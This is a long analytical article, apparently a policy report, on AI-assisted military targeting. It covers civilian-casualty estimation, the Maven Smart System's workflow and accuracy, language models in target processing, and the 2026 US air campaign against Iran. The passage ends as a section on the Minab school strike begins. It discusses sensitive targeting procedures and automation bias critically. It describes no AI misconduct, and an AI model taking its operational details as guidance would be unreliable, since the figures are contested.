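Just Security expects Israel to argue that, in the first days of the war, it had no feasible way to get better information and that a statistical estimate was better than none. Israel would probably add that Hamas put civilians in danger by operating among them. The first argument may well hold for urgent strikes early in the war. It is much weaker for later, planned attacks on homes, because Gaza is about 40 kilometres long and drones watched all of it around the clock.

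A similar failure occurred in 2002, when the Israeli air force killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehade and 14 bystanders. An official Israeli commission concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put enough resources into examining the expected harm to civilians. By that reasoning, officers who can look at a house before bombing it should do so.

### Would better software help?

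One argument for automating these estimates is that the manual procedure can give inconsistent results. Under US rules, analysts may base an estimate on either the civilian building nearest the target or the weakest one in the area, and the second choice can produce a higher casualty figure. Two trained analysts can therefore reach different estimates for the same strike. A program would apply one rule every time, keep a record of it, and check every building in the database equally thoroughly at any hour. The Pentagon has already automated part of the work with a tool called the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine.

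Better population data would help still more. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his colleagues had relied on old census figures. He later worked with an American university on tools that use combined phone records to show when people are in an area. Israel also used such records in Gaza, but its system multiplied old population figures by a rough average, while Garlasco wanted to replace out-of-date figures with observations.

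Software might also trace harm that people tend to overlook. If a strike on a power station stops the water pumps, patients in a hospital across the city may die days later. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) notes that the law requires commanders to consider such indirect and delayed effects, and that promoters of AI tools say the tools can handle this complexity. A program could follow the links from power to water to hospital faster than an analyst could, if someone has recorded which pumps depend on which station.

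Statistical estimates can also be more accurate than traditional intelligence. Just Security gives the example of Allied mathematicians in the Second World War, who used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Conventional intelligence had suggested 1,400, and German records later showed 245.

But the mathematicians were estimating a total, which averages are suited to, and they eventually learned the true figure. The Israeli army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so its officers could not learn how far off the phone estimates were. Senior officials kept using the method after repeated warnings from inside the army and from American officers. In Just Security's view, failing to look before strikes and failing to check afterwards both breach the duty to take precautions, though it acknowledges that no treaty expressly requires a review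 after an attack.

American practice had a milder form of the same gap. Garlasco said the military had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015 and did not compare predicted with actual deaths. The Pentagon replied that it was generally impractical to isolate the effect of one tool. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, because he had seen predictions and outcomes differ. Recalibration could raise or lower the estimates, since commanders may be refusing some strikes because the current estimates are too high.

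A program can make an unchecked estimate more dangerous by making it look precise. An officer who sees the number two on a screen cannot tell from it that someone multiplied a ten-year-old figure by the average for a whole neighbourhood. The American procedure partly addresses this problem by requiring analysts to tell the commander about weaknesses in the data. If they have no image of the area from the past 90 days, for example, they must present that as an additional risk. Software could do the same for population figures by showing their date and a range, such as "0 to 14", instead of a single number.

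Users would still be tempted to treat the output as the decision even if it showed its uncertainty. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection gradually weakens when states accept probabilities in place of legal assessment. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, argues that this shift is part of a broader trend and that AI alone did not cause it. The American and Israeli limits support that view because officers set them by hand, though software makes it possible to apply a bad limit to thousands of houses.

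The Pentagon (US Department of War, 2026) includes a case in its annual report on civilian casualties only if it concludes that harm was "more likely than not". That rule is sensible for a public list but would be a poor one for testing predictions. Suppose investigators find, for each of ten strikes, a 40 percent chance that one civilian died. The best estimate is four deaths, but the official count is zero. An algorithm calibrated against that count would predict no civilian deaths from similar strikes.

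## The Maven Smart System

Until a few years ago, American military staff had to move a target's details by hand through eight or nine separate computer systems before striking it. The Maven Smart System puts that work on one map, which shows images of the target, the aircraft and guns within reach, and the civilians in the area. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* pieces together how it works from Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished documents from Palantir (the data company that built it), and a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Manson interviewed hundreds of people for the book, and much of what outsiders know about the programme, whose budget is classified, depends on her sources.

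### Project Maven and the platform

The Maven Smart System came after Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to apply computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to drone video. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System displays the objects that Maven's computer vision finds, alongside many other kinds of data, and lets users plan and order a strike.

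Separate offices have run Maven's computer vision and the Maven Smart System since 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over the computer vision and calls it NGA Maven (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘unchained’*, 2025). The Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences.

Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran the project until late 2021. To win support for it, a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. That impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project.

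Special operations forces in Somalia received the first algorithms in December 2017 and soon disconnected them. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson said the software judged each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and it picked up everything. The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, which could hide a weapon on his shoulder. During a later raid, the software spotted someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, and some sceptics began to change their minds.

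Cukor had hoped that Google would build a display for all this, a kind of Google Earth for war. Google decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir's prototype beat the alternatives. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, first experimented with it in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

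### From a yellow box to a strike

The process begins with data. In 2024 the system at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. These can include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals, social media posts and reports on the readiness of friendly units. Cukor has said that before his analysts had such software, they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

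Suppose one of those sources is live video of a road, and the computer vision detects a vehicle that could be a rocket launcher. A yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. The user compares the image with other data for the same spot and accepts or rejects the label. If the user selects the vehicle as a target, it goes onto a target board, a shared list that shows staff how far each target has progressed. The software then proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, ranked by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, and if the chain of command approves, the order goes out. Afterwards, staff use the same video feeds to assess the damage and record their assessment in the system.

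| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Merges the data sources on one map | Chooses what to display |
| Detect | Marks and labels possible targets | Accepts or rejects the label |
| Nominate | Places the target on the board | Selects the target and moves it forward |
| Pair | Proposes and ranks weapons | Picks an option |
| Approve | Carries the request to the right commander | Approves or refuses |
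| Order | Sends the target data and the order to the unit | Fires the weapon |
| Assess | Displays the video and stores the reports | Judges the damage |

In this arrangement, people still act at every step, but often with a single click. Manson found that in 2023 and 2024 the system's developers counted six points where people were involved in their own decision loop. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and people were becoming supervisors at a fourth. The final decision to strike stayed with the commander.

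An operator can click to approve a target after ten minutes of study or none at all. An artillery targeter who was sceptical at first told Manson that he came to agree with the algorithm's recommendations in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He could see little of why the machine had marked each target, according to GZERO Media (2026). This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, though one man's recollection doesn't show how common it is.

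The same design could make mistakes easier to investigate. The system tags each piece of data, so an investigator could in principle reconstruct what an officer saw before approving a strike, and for how long. This would help outsiders only if the military published the records. Commanders could also use them to see which of their staff never reject a proposed strike.

### How directly an approval can reach a weapon

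In some units, nobody has to retype coordinates to pass an approved target to the artillery. Once a person has approved the target, the Maven Smart System sends the target data and fire orders automatically, and the Army's version connects directly to AFATDS, the older artillery software, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report.

Palantir gave Janes a more detailed account in May 2026. Its representatives described an arrangement in which an operator approves a target and the software connects everything from the sensor to the weapon, according to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on by phone or tablet. In another example, the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military radio data link, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to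 confirm by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, said a person stays in the loop and customers decide how much to automate within the law. Janes understood that some European armed forces have gone further than others, but did not name them.

Two people act in the Link 16 example, the operator who approves the strike and the pilot who fires. The pilot provides a second check if he can see the target or has been watching the area. If he is 50 kilometres away and has received only coordinates, he can check little more than whether the shot is possible and safe for his aircraft. With a ground launcher or an armed drone, the same software could work without the pilot, and the operator's approval would then be the last human act.

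Such a weapon would still count only as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it supported Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated", Kraus reports. His prediction is not Pentagon policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify that a person must approve each strike.

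### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

The 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers and engineers practise the whole chain, from finding a possible target to firing on it. The exercises start with simulations and end with live rounds fired at practice targets. Companies revised their software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises.

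The best-known result comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 people and is widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history.

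Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, attended one of the exercises and had data from the corps. Because the system was in operational use, she gave no figures for how many targets either cell handled, how long each target took or how many were wrong. The comparison therefore depends on a measure of performance that readers cannot inspect. There are other reasons to treat it with care:

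- The 2003 cell was working in a war, against an enemy who hid and moved. The corps was working in an exercise.
- The 20 people do not include the engineers who worked beside the soldiers or the staff who collected and labelled the images. At least 21 companies helped to build the system.
- The study came out of a collaboration with the corps and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. According to Kraus, Cukor had worked with the same laboratory on an early platform for displaying Maven's detections.

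NGA's director and several later papers have repeated the figure without measuring it separately. Even if a large correction raised the number from 20 people to 200, the corps would still have done the work with a tenth of the staff.

The same study records the Army's next goal, which was for units to make 1,000 good battlefield decisions in an hour. The number has since circulated as a measure of what Maven can do, but it began as something Army leaders hoped for. In May 2025, NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, still described it as a vision the Army was trying to meet. The decisions include dismissing targets, so 1,000 decisions could lead to far fewer strikes.

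If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A single commander who had to approve all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. A staff could spend more time on the hard cases by setting rules for the easy ones, such as automatically dismissing every vehicle inside a protected area, but people would then be deciding on rules and exceptions instead of individual targets.

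The corps' record in a real war was much lower. From the spring of 2022 it used Maven to send Ukraine "points of interest", which gave the time, elevation and slightly imprecise location of something Ukraine might want to hit. The Americans avoided the word "target" so as not to appear to be fighting Russia themselves. They sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. These were finished nominations, whereas the Army's 1,000 includes rejections. The war persuaded many in the Pentagon that the platform was useful, even though its algorithms had trouble in Ukraine.

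### How well the software recognises a tank

The most direct comparison of Maven's algorithms with people dates from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank in various kinds of images 84 percent of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60 percent of the time. The software's accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to the Kyiv Independent, which relayed the figures.

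The software can still be useful despite these numbers because it can examine all the video. Suppose 100 tanks are spread evenly through a day's video, and analysts have time to watch a tenth of it. They would identify about eight tanks, while the software would identify 60, or 30 in snow. The shortage of analysts is severe. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

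The figures leave out how often the software mistakes other objects for tanks, which matters more to the people inside those objects. The evidence on these false alarms is older and weaker. Kraus notes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early deployment in Somalia. The people who check detections can remove many of these errors, but each false alarm takes time they could have spent on a genuine target.

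Accuracy also depends heavily on where the software is used. In the first field trials in the Middle East, in 2017, algorithms watching video from a small drone correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60 percent of the time. After little more than a week and several software updates, they reached about 80 percent, according to UAS Vision. The tank figure from seven years later does not show that Maven got worse, because the two tests used different objects and images.

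*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where the same models had to detect people against green jungle instead of pale, dusty ground. In Ukraine the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 images that people had to label correctly, so developers could not quickly prepare for every new landscape. At sea, spray on a camera lens could make the software lose track of a ship.

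Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and the developers then improved it. Probasco also reports that operators sometimes switched algorithms off when their accuracy dropped. The system needs users who are this sceptical. They could notice the drop only because they were comparing the software's labels with the images. Making a thousand decisions an hour would reduce the time for this checking more than for any other part of the work.

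CSIS states that the system's performance has improved dramatically since the 2024 assessment, so the old accuracy figures are a poor guide to its current performance. They are still a useful warning against relying on any single accuracy number. A commander moving to a new region would want to know how the current model performs there, in that season, on the objects he is looking for.

### What language models added

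Palantir later added large language models to the system to answer questions about the objects that computer vision labels in images. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that a language model can look for patterns over time across thousands of detections. It can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and suggest courses of action. An analyst might ask which vehicles have visited a depot more than twice in the past week, and get an answer in a sentence instead of searching the map.

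Reports conflict on how much faster language models made the work. Some put the system's capacity at 5,000 targets an hour and others at 5,000 a day. The claim of a speedup goes back to Manson's book, in which an unnamed NGA official says language models increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Manson told GZERO Media that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 a day afterwards.

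The daily figure also fits the official's two multiples. If staff could handle 100 targets a day without the software, a tenfold gain would make that 1,000, and a further fivefold gain 5,000. CSIS likewise says that the more than 1,000 strikes on the first day of the war against Iran were ten times what had been possible before. A rate of 5,000 an hour would be 24 times as high, and whoever first used it may have confused it with the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

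The daily figure is weak evidence because it comes from one anonymous official and Manson does not specify what "processing" a target includes. A system might list 5,000 possible targets in a day when staff have time to validate only a few hundred. Language models also make errors that are harder to spot than a box around the wrong vehicle. If a model summarises twelve reports and gets one wrong, the user has to check the reports to find the mistake. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up, and that the military does not yet have sufficient fixes for invented answers and bias.

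### Barisha and Somalia

The first disputed strike to which Maven's detection is known to have contributed took place in October 2019 in the Syrian village of Barisha, while American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi (2026) reconstructs the strike in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, using Manson's book and earlier reporting by the American broadcaster NPR.

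A farm worker named Barakat was about 300 metres from the compound, on his way home with two friends after a day at an olive press. Most of the American sensors were pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected the men's vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

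If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle at Barisha. Somebody then had to judge, in the middle of a raid, whether it was a threat, and judged wrongly. A more accurate detector would have found the same vehicle, and without any detector the three men might have driven home unnoticed.

Supporters of Maven argue that better software might have prevented some strikes. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in a strike that did not involve Maven. A member of the Maven team later blamed the deaths on the delay that followed Google's withdrawal. The argument has some basis, since an Air Force review found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. Software that reliably marked children might have prevented the strike, although the crew would still have had to act on the warning in time.

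Single cases can support either side, so Airwars also looked at a whole campaign. The group has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Manson's reporting dated Maven's arrival there to December 2017. Airwars compared the two years before that month with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
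|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher average toll for the other 19 or so. The share of harmful strikes rose from about nine out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

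The larger problem is that several things changed at once. Earlier in 2017, President Donald Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement of near certainty that strikes there would not harm civilians. This change alone would probably have led to more strikes and more deaths, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from Maven's.

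It is also unclear how much the military used Maven. The operators in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms, so the software may have influenced few or no strikes for part of the "after" period. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept, Airwars' partner in the investigation, concluded that measuring AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". Maven could have added to the deaths by helping staff find more people to attack, or it could have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would have caused.

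Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that the Somali data contain no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, is sound. It weakens the case of officials who present the reduction as fact, but it does not show that Maven made strikes more dangerous. With a record of which strikes used the software, the Pentagon could test both claims by comparing strikes with and without it in the same region under the same rules.

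### From experiment to permanent programme

The Pentagon has expanded the system without waiting for such a test. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own budget line, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. The memo promised stable funding and described the platform as part of the effort to link sensors and weapons across the armed forces, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an Army account of the software in V Corps, quotes a soldier welcoming the announcement. The computer-vision programme had received the same status in November 2023.

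Every American combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System. The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* reports that NATO finalised the purchase of its own version on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, and planned to begin using it within 30 days. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the system and a related programme, the Joint Fires Network.

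Published user numbers for NGA Maven, the imagery tool, and the Palantir platform are sometimes mixed up. Whitworth announced 20,000 active users of NGA Maven in May 2025, and later accounts applied that number to the Palantir platform. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the platform's users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September.

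Many of these users never work on targeting, because the Pentagon also uses the platform for logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* describes plans to extend it further. Commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked. Mazol linked the doubling in users since January to the war with Iran.

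## The 2026 air campaign against Iran and the line between planned and on-the-spot strikes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026, starting a war that brought the Maven Smart System many new users. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days, until a ceasefire on 7 April. CBS News (2026) reported that the ceasefire still held in mid-May, although the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and the two sides had recently exchanged fire. American staff used the same platform for targets they had studied for years and for targets that turned up during the war, so the campaign is a good case for examining whether automation reduces the difference between deliberate and dynamic targeting.

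### A thousand targets in a day

The best-known figure, more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, came from General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about 57 hours into the campaign, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, issued the later totals in the table, which appear in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, a report by Israel National News, and two fact sheets, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). The final figure is a White House count cited in Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

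| Time since the start | Targets struck so far | Rough daily rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | more than 1,250 | 250 |
| Just under 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | 350 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 450 |
| 29 days | more than 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 days | more than 13,000 | 220 |

The first day's strikes relied heavily on preparation. General Caine said that salvos of long-range weapons from across the region hit hundreds of preplanned targets, and he credited "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning" (U.S. Department of War, 2026). A force that has prepared for years can launch a thousand strikes at once with or without AI. The later average of roughly 325 strikes a day is a better measure of how fast the staff could keep working, though it still combines preplanned targets with new ones.

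Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, write that American forces engaged about 5,000 targets within 96 hours. Central Command counted fewer than 2,000 over almost the same period, and a Pentagon official later gave a figure of 2,000 under oath, so the lower figure is safer to use.

### Was it bigger than 2003?

The White House's *America's Warriors Are Obliterating Iranian Terror Regime with Unrelenting Force* (2026) quoted officials at a Pentagon briefing as saying that Epic Fury had already delivered "twice the air power" of the "shock and awe" that opened the Iraq war in 2003. They gave no unit for air power. The claim may be true of bombs dropped in the first days, but it is not true of the two campaigns as a whole.

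Coalition fighters and bombers flew about 20,700 sorties in 30 days during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 690 a day (U.S. Air Force, *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, 2003). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the Senate that his forces flew more than 10,200 sorties against Iran in 38 days, or about 270 a day, and carried out 13,500 strikes (Cooper, *Statement for the Record*, 2026). One of his command's fact sheets listed 11,000 "combat flights" by day 29, so the two documents must use different definitions of a flight, but both figures give a daily rate far below that of 2003.

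Comparing targets is harder because in 2003 the Air Force counted aim points, the exact spots its weapons were meant to hit, and a large target can have several. Air Force Magazine (2003) reports 19,898 aim points struck, about 660 a day, compared with 340 targets a day in Iran. The two counts are probably more comparable than they seem, because Cooper said his forces had used just over 2,000 munitions on the first 2,000 or so targets, about one per target.

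Most of the 2003 strikes, however, needed little work from a targeting staff. About 78 percent supported ground forces, often with aircraft patrolling a "kill box", an area where crews could attack the enemy units they found. Without those strikes, the 2003 rate falls to about 145 aim points a day. By that measure, the Iran campaign handled a little over twice as many targets a day. It had about 200 fighters at the start, while the 2003 coalition had more than 700.

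That is a real gain, but well short of the tenfold increase that CSIS claims for the first day. The 2003 staff put 25,240 aim points on its planned lists in 30 days, more than 800 a day, without AI. This took many people, and the air operations centre had 1,966 on 21 March 2003. That is close to the "more than 2,000" in the famous comparison with the 18th Airborne Corps's 20-person cell, which suggests that the comparison was between a small cell and an entire headquarters.

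### What officials said the software did

Cooper gave the first official account in a video on 11 March. He said that "advanced AI tools" helped staff sift data and turned processes that took hours or days into seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any system.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, went further in May. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, Stanley (2026) wrote that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled" the strikes on 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later he wrote that they had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region "from weeks to hours". He did not define either interval. Seconds is plausible for finding a launcher's coordinates or listing the aircraft within range, and hours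 is plausible for getting a target through a whole staff. In his written statement to the Senate the same day, Cooper credited aircrews, cheap attack drones and Arab partners, and did not mention AI.

In June Stanley swore in a court declaration that Maven had enabled strikes on 2,000 distinct targets in 96 hours, and praised the efficiency of a government version of Grok, xAI's language model. Headlines such as eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* gave Grok most of the credit, but the quoted passages of the declaration credit Maven with the 2,000 targets. According to reporting from March, Maven was then running on Anthropic's Claude, which the administration was replacing, so it is unclear how much either model contributed in those four days.

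Only one official claim about speed specifies a clear start and end point. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force special operations said AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That figure covers warnings that protect crews and doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target.

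### How the target list grew

The United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of places that an enemy might use. Each place has a number and one agency responsible for updating its entry. The *Washington Post* explained this system in a March story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

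Before the war, planners added to their stock of targets. Israeli intelligence supplied many of the locations, two people familiar with the planning told the *Post*. Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Another source said staff added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack. Nobody has said how many of those came from Maven, or what vetting they received.

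Many older entries had gone unchecked for far longer than internal rules allowed, according to a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst in a Sky documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey discuss. He said that the rules required staff to recheck developed targets every three to five years, and that analysts had warned their superiors, who found the state of the files acceptable. This is one man's allegation, but it fits with other accounts. Three people who know the vetting process told the *Post* that older targets may not have had a fresh check given the speed and scale of the campaign.

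Suppose the list held 10,000 developed files. Checking each one every four years would mean reviewing ten files per working day. If those reviews lapsed and war was four weeks away, sixty analysts would each have to check six files a day, without a day off, to catch up. That is a lot of work for one headquarters, but a country preparing its largest air campaign in two decades could have found sixty analysts. The military did send extra analysts to vet targets after the campaign began.

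In July Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios, as cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI targeting work, had warned in March about what happens when the pressure to find more targets rises. He wanted checks to make sure new target nominations were legitimate.

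### When a planned strike moves at the speed of an urgent one

Under military doctrine, planners spend days preparing a strike on a planned target but accept less information about an urgent one because it is about to leave. In 2003, planned and urgent strikes also went through separate processes. A special procedure handled "time-sensitive" targets, which meant only enemy leaders, weapons of mass destruction and terrorists, while aircraft already in the air attacked other important mobile targets. The Air Force counted 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against the other mobile targets, about 28 a day in total.

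Maven handles both planned and on-the-spot strikes. According to CSIS's summary, Palantir's documentation lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" and live detection as basic functions of the product. An officer therefore sees a missile factory from a ten-year-old file and a launcher that a drone found five minutes ago on the same board, with the same buttons for each.

Under the older timetable, the factory might be nominated on Monday and struck on Thursday. If staff can now synchronise targeting in hours, as Stanley says, the bombs could fall on Monday night. That timing would make it a dynamic strike, even though the factory was never going to move. Whether the change does any harm depends on how those three days were used. Nothing is lost if the file was mostly waiting for aircraft or for someone to retype it, but if an analyst at another agency used the time to look at a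 recent photograph, the faster timetable removes the check that made the strike deliberate in more than name. Woodcock and Dorsey make this point about "friction", which they regard as giving people room to verify and doubt.

Planned strikes can rely on outdated target files, a danger that urgent strikes mostly avoid. To attack a moving launcher, somebody must find it, fix its position and keep a sensor on it, so at least one person has looked at it that day. A factory on an approved target list can be struck without anyone looking at it again. Its number, folder and place on the list suggest that it has been checked, but the last person to examine the site may have done so years ago. On the first day of the campaign, which was the most heavily planned, an American missile hit a school in Minab whose site had once been part of a naval base.

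Software can also shorten the step after a strike. Klare reports that Maven, with Claude, could read damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Officers can still wait for the fuller damage assessment that doctrine normally expects before a second strike, but they no longer have to wait because the target list takes so long to prepare.

Much of the campaign did not require this speed. Cooper's statement lists more than 1,450 strikes on weapons factories, more than 700 on naval mine targets, over 2,000 on command and control, about 800 on drone units and their storage, and more than 450 on ballistic missile storage and systems. Only the last two groups obviously include mobile targets, and even they include warehouses. These categories cover less than half of the 13,500 strikes, so the share of mobile targets could be higher. But staff could presumably have spent another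 day planning the strikes on most of the factories.

Urgency alone does not relax an attacker's legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, a duty also found in the US military's law-of-war manual. More time makes more checking feasible, so the duty requires more checking for a factory than for a launcher. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that a fast routine will change what officers consider feasible, until an hour-long check seems unreasonable. They also argue that attacking on information known to be outdated is closer to recklessness than to accident. That argument is strong if the former analyst is right and the commanders knew what he knew, but there is no public evidence yet on whether they did.

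### The case that the line still holds

Supporters of the platform think the same merger improves urgent strikes. CSIS judges that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour. When a drone finds a launcher, the officer can see in one place the earlier images of the site, nearby protected buildings and reports from other sensors. In 2003, staff would have had to telephone for some of this information, and would have skipped it if the launcher was about to leave. Urgent targets can now get some of the scrutiny that only planned ones used to receive. This argument seems right, and the added scrutiny matters most for mobile targets near civilians.

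Doctrine still requires validation for both planned and on-the-spot strikes. A former senior defence official told the *Post* that legal advisers review each target nomination and that a three-star commander usually approves it, or someone higher if the target is sensitive. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that AI can help with validation while lawyers and commanders keep their roles, and attributes the error at Minab to flawed intelligence. Officials gave the *New York Times* a similar account, saying new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

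The outdated files predate Maven, and a staff using paper folders could also have bombed from them, but more slowly and with more people handling each folder. Larry Lewis, the civilian-casualty researcher, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which copies the existing process "can speed up that type of error". He added that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm. One simple tool would use Maven's data tags to show when an analyst last reviewed a file and block old files until someone reviewed them again.

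Written rules are also weak evidence of how carefully staff review targets during a busy week. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review a target, and *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported similar warnings at a Washington hearing in September. Academics at Newcastle University (2026) wrote that the administration had sidelined and fired military lawyers and almost dismantled the system for avoiding civilian casualties. If so, a requirement for legal review is a weaker safeguard than it was, whatever software the staff uses.

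### What the Pentagon has not released

Central Command has not said how many of the 13,000 targets were deliberate and how many dynamic. It has also withheld how long each took from nomination to approval, how many nominations the staff rejected, how old the target files were and which targets Maven proposed. The rules of engagement and the details of who could approve what remain classified. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into the school strike by late November, O'Connor reported.

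Some of this information could be published without helping an enemy. The Air Force's count of planned aim points, time-sensitive missions and dynamic missions in Iraq is dated 30 April 2003, twelve days after the end of the period it covers. The Pentagon has published no equivalent for the Iran campaign in the eight months since the ceasefire.

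## The Minab school strike

American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The school was on the list of planned targets for the first day of the war. It shared a block with naval buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of the same base. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the public account depends on satellite images, Iranian records and anonymous officials who spoke to reporters. These sources agree on enough to trace the error from an old database entry to the strike.

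### A school in the file of a naval base

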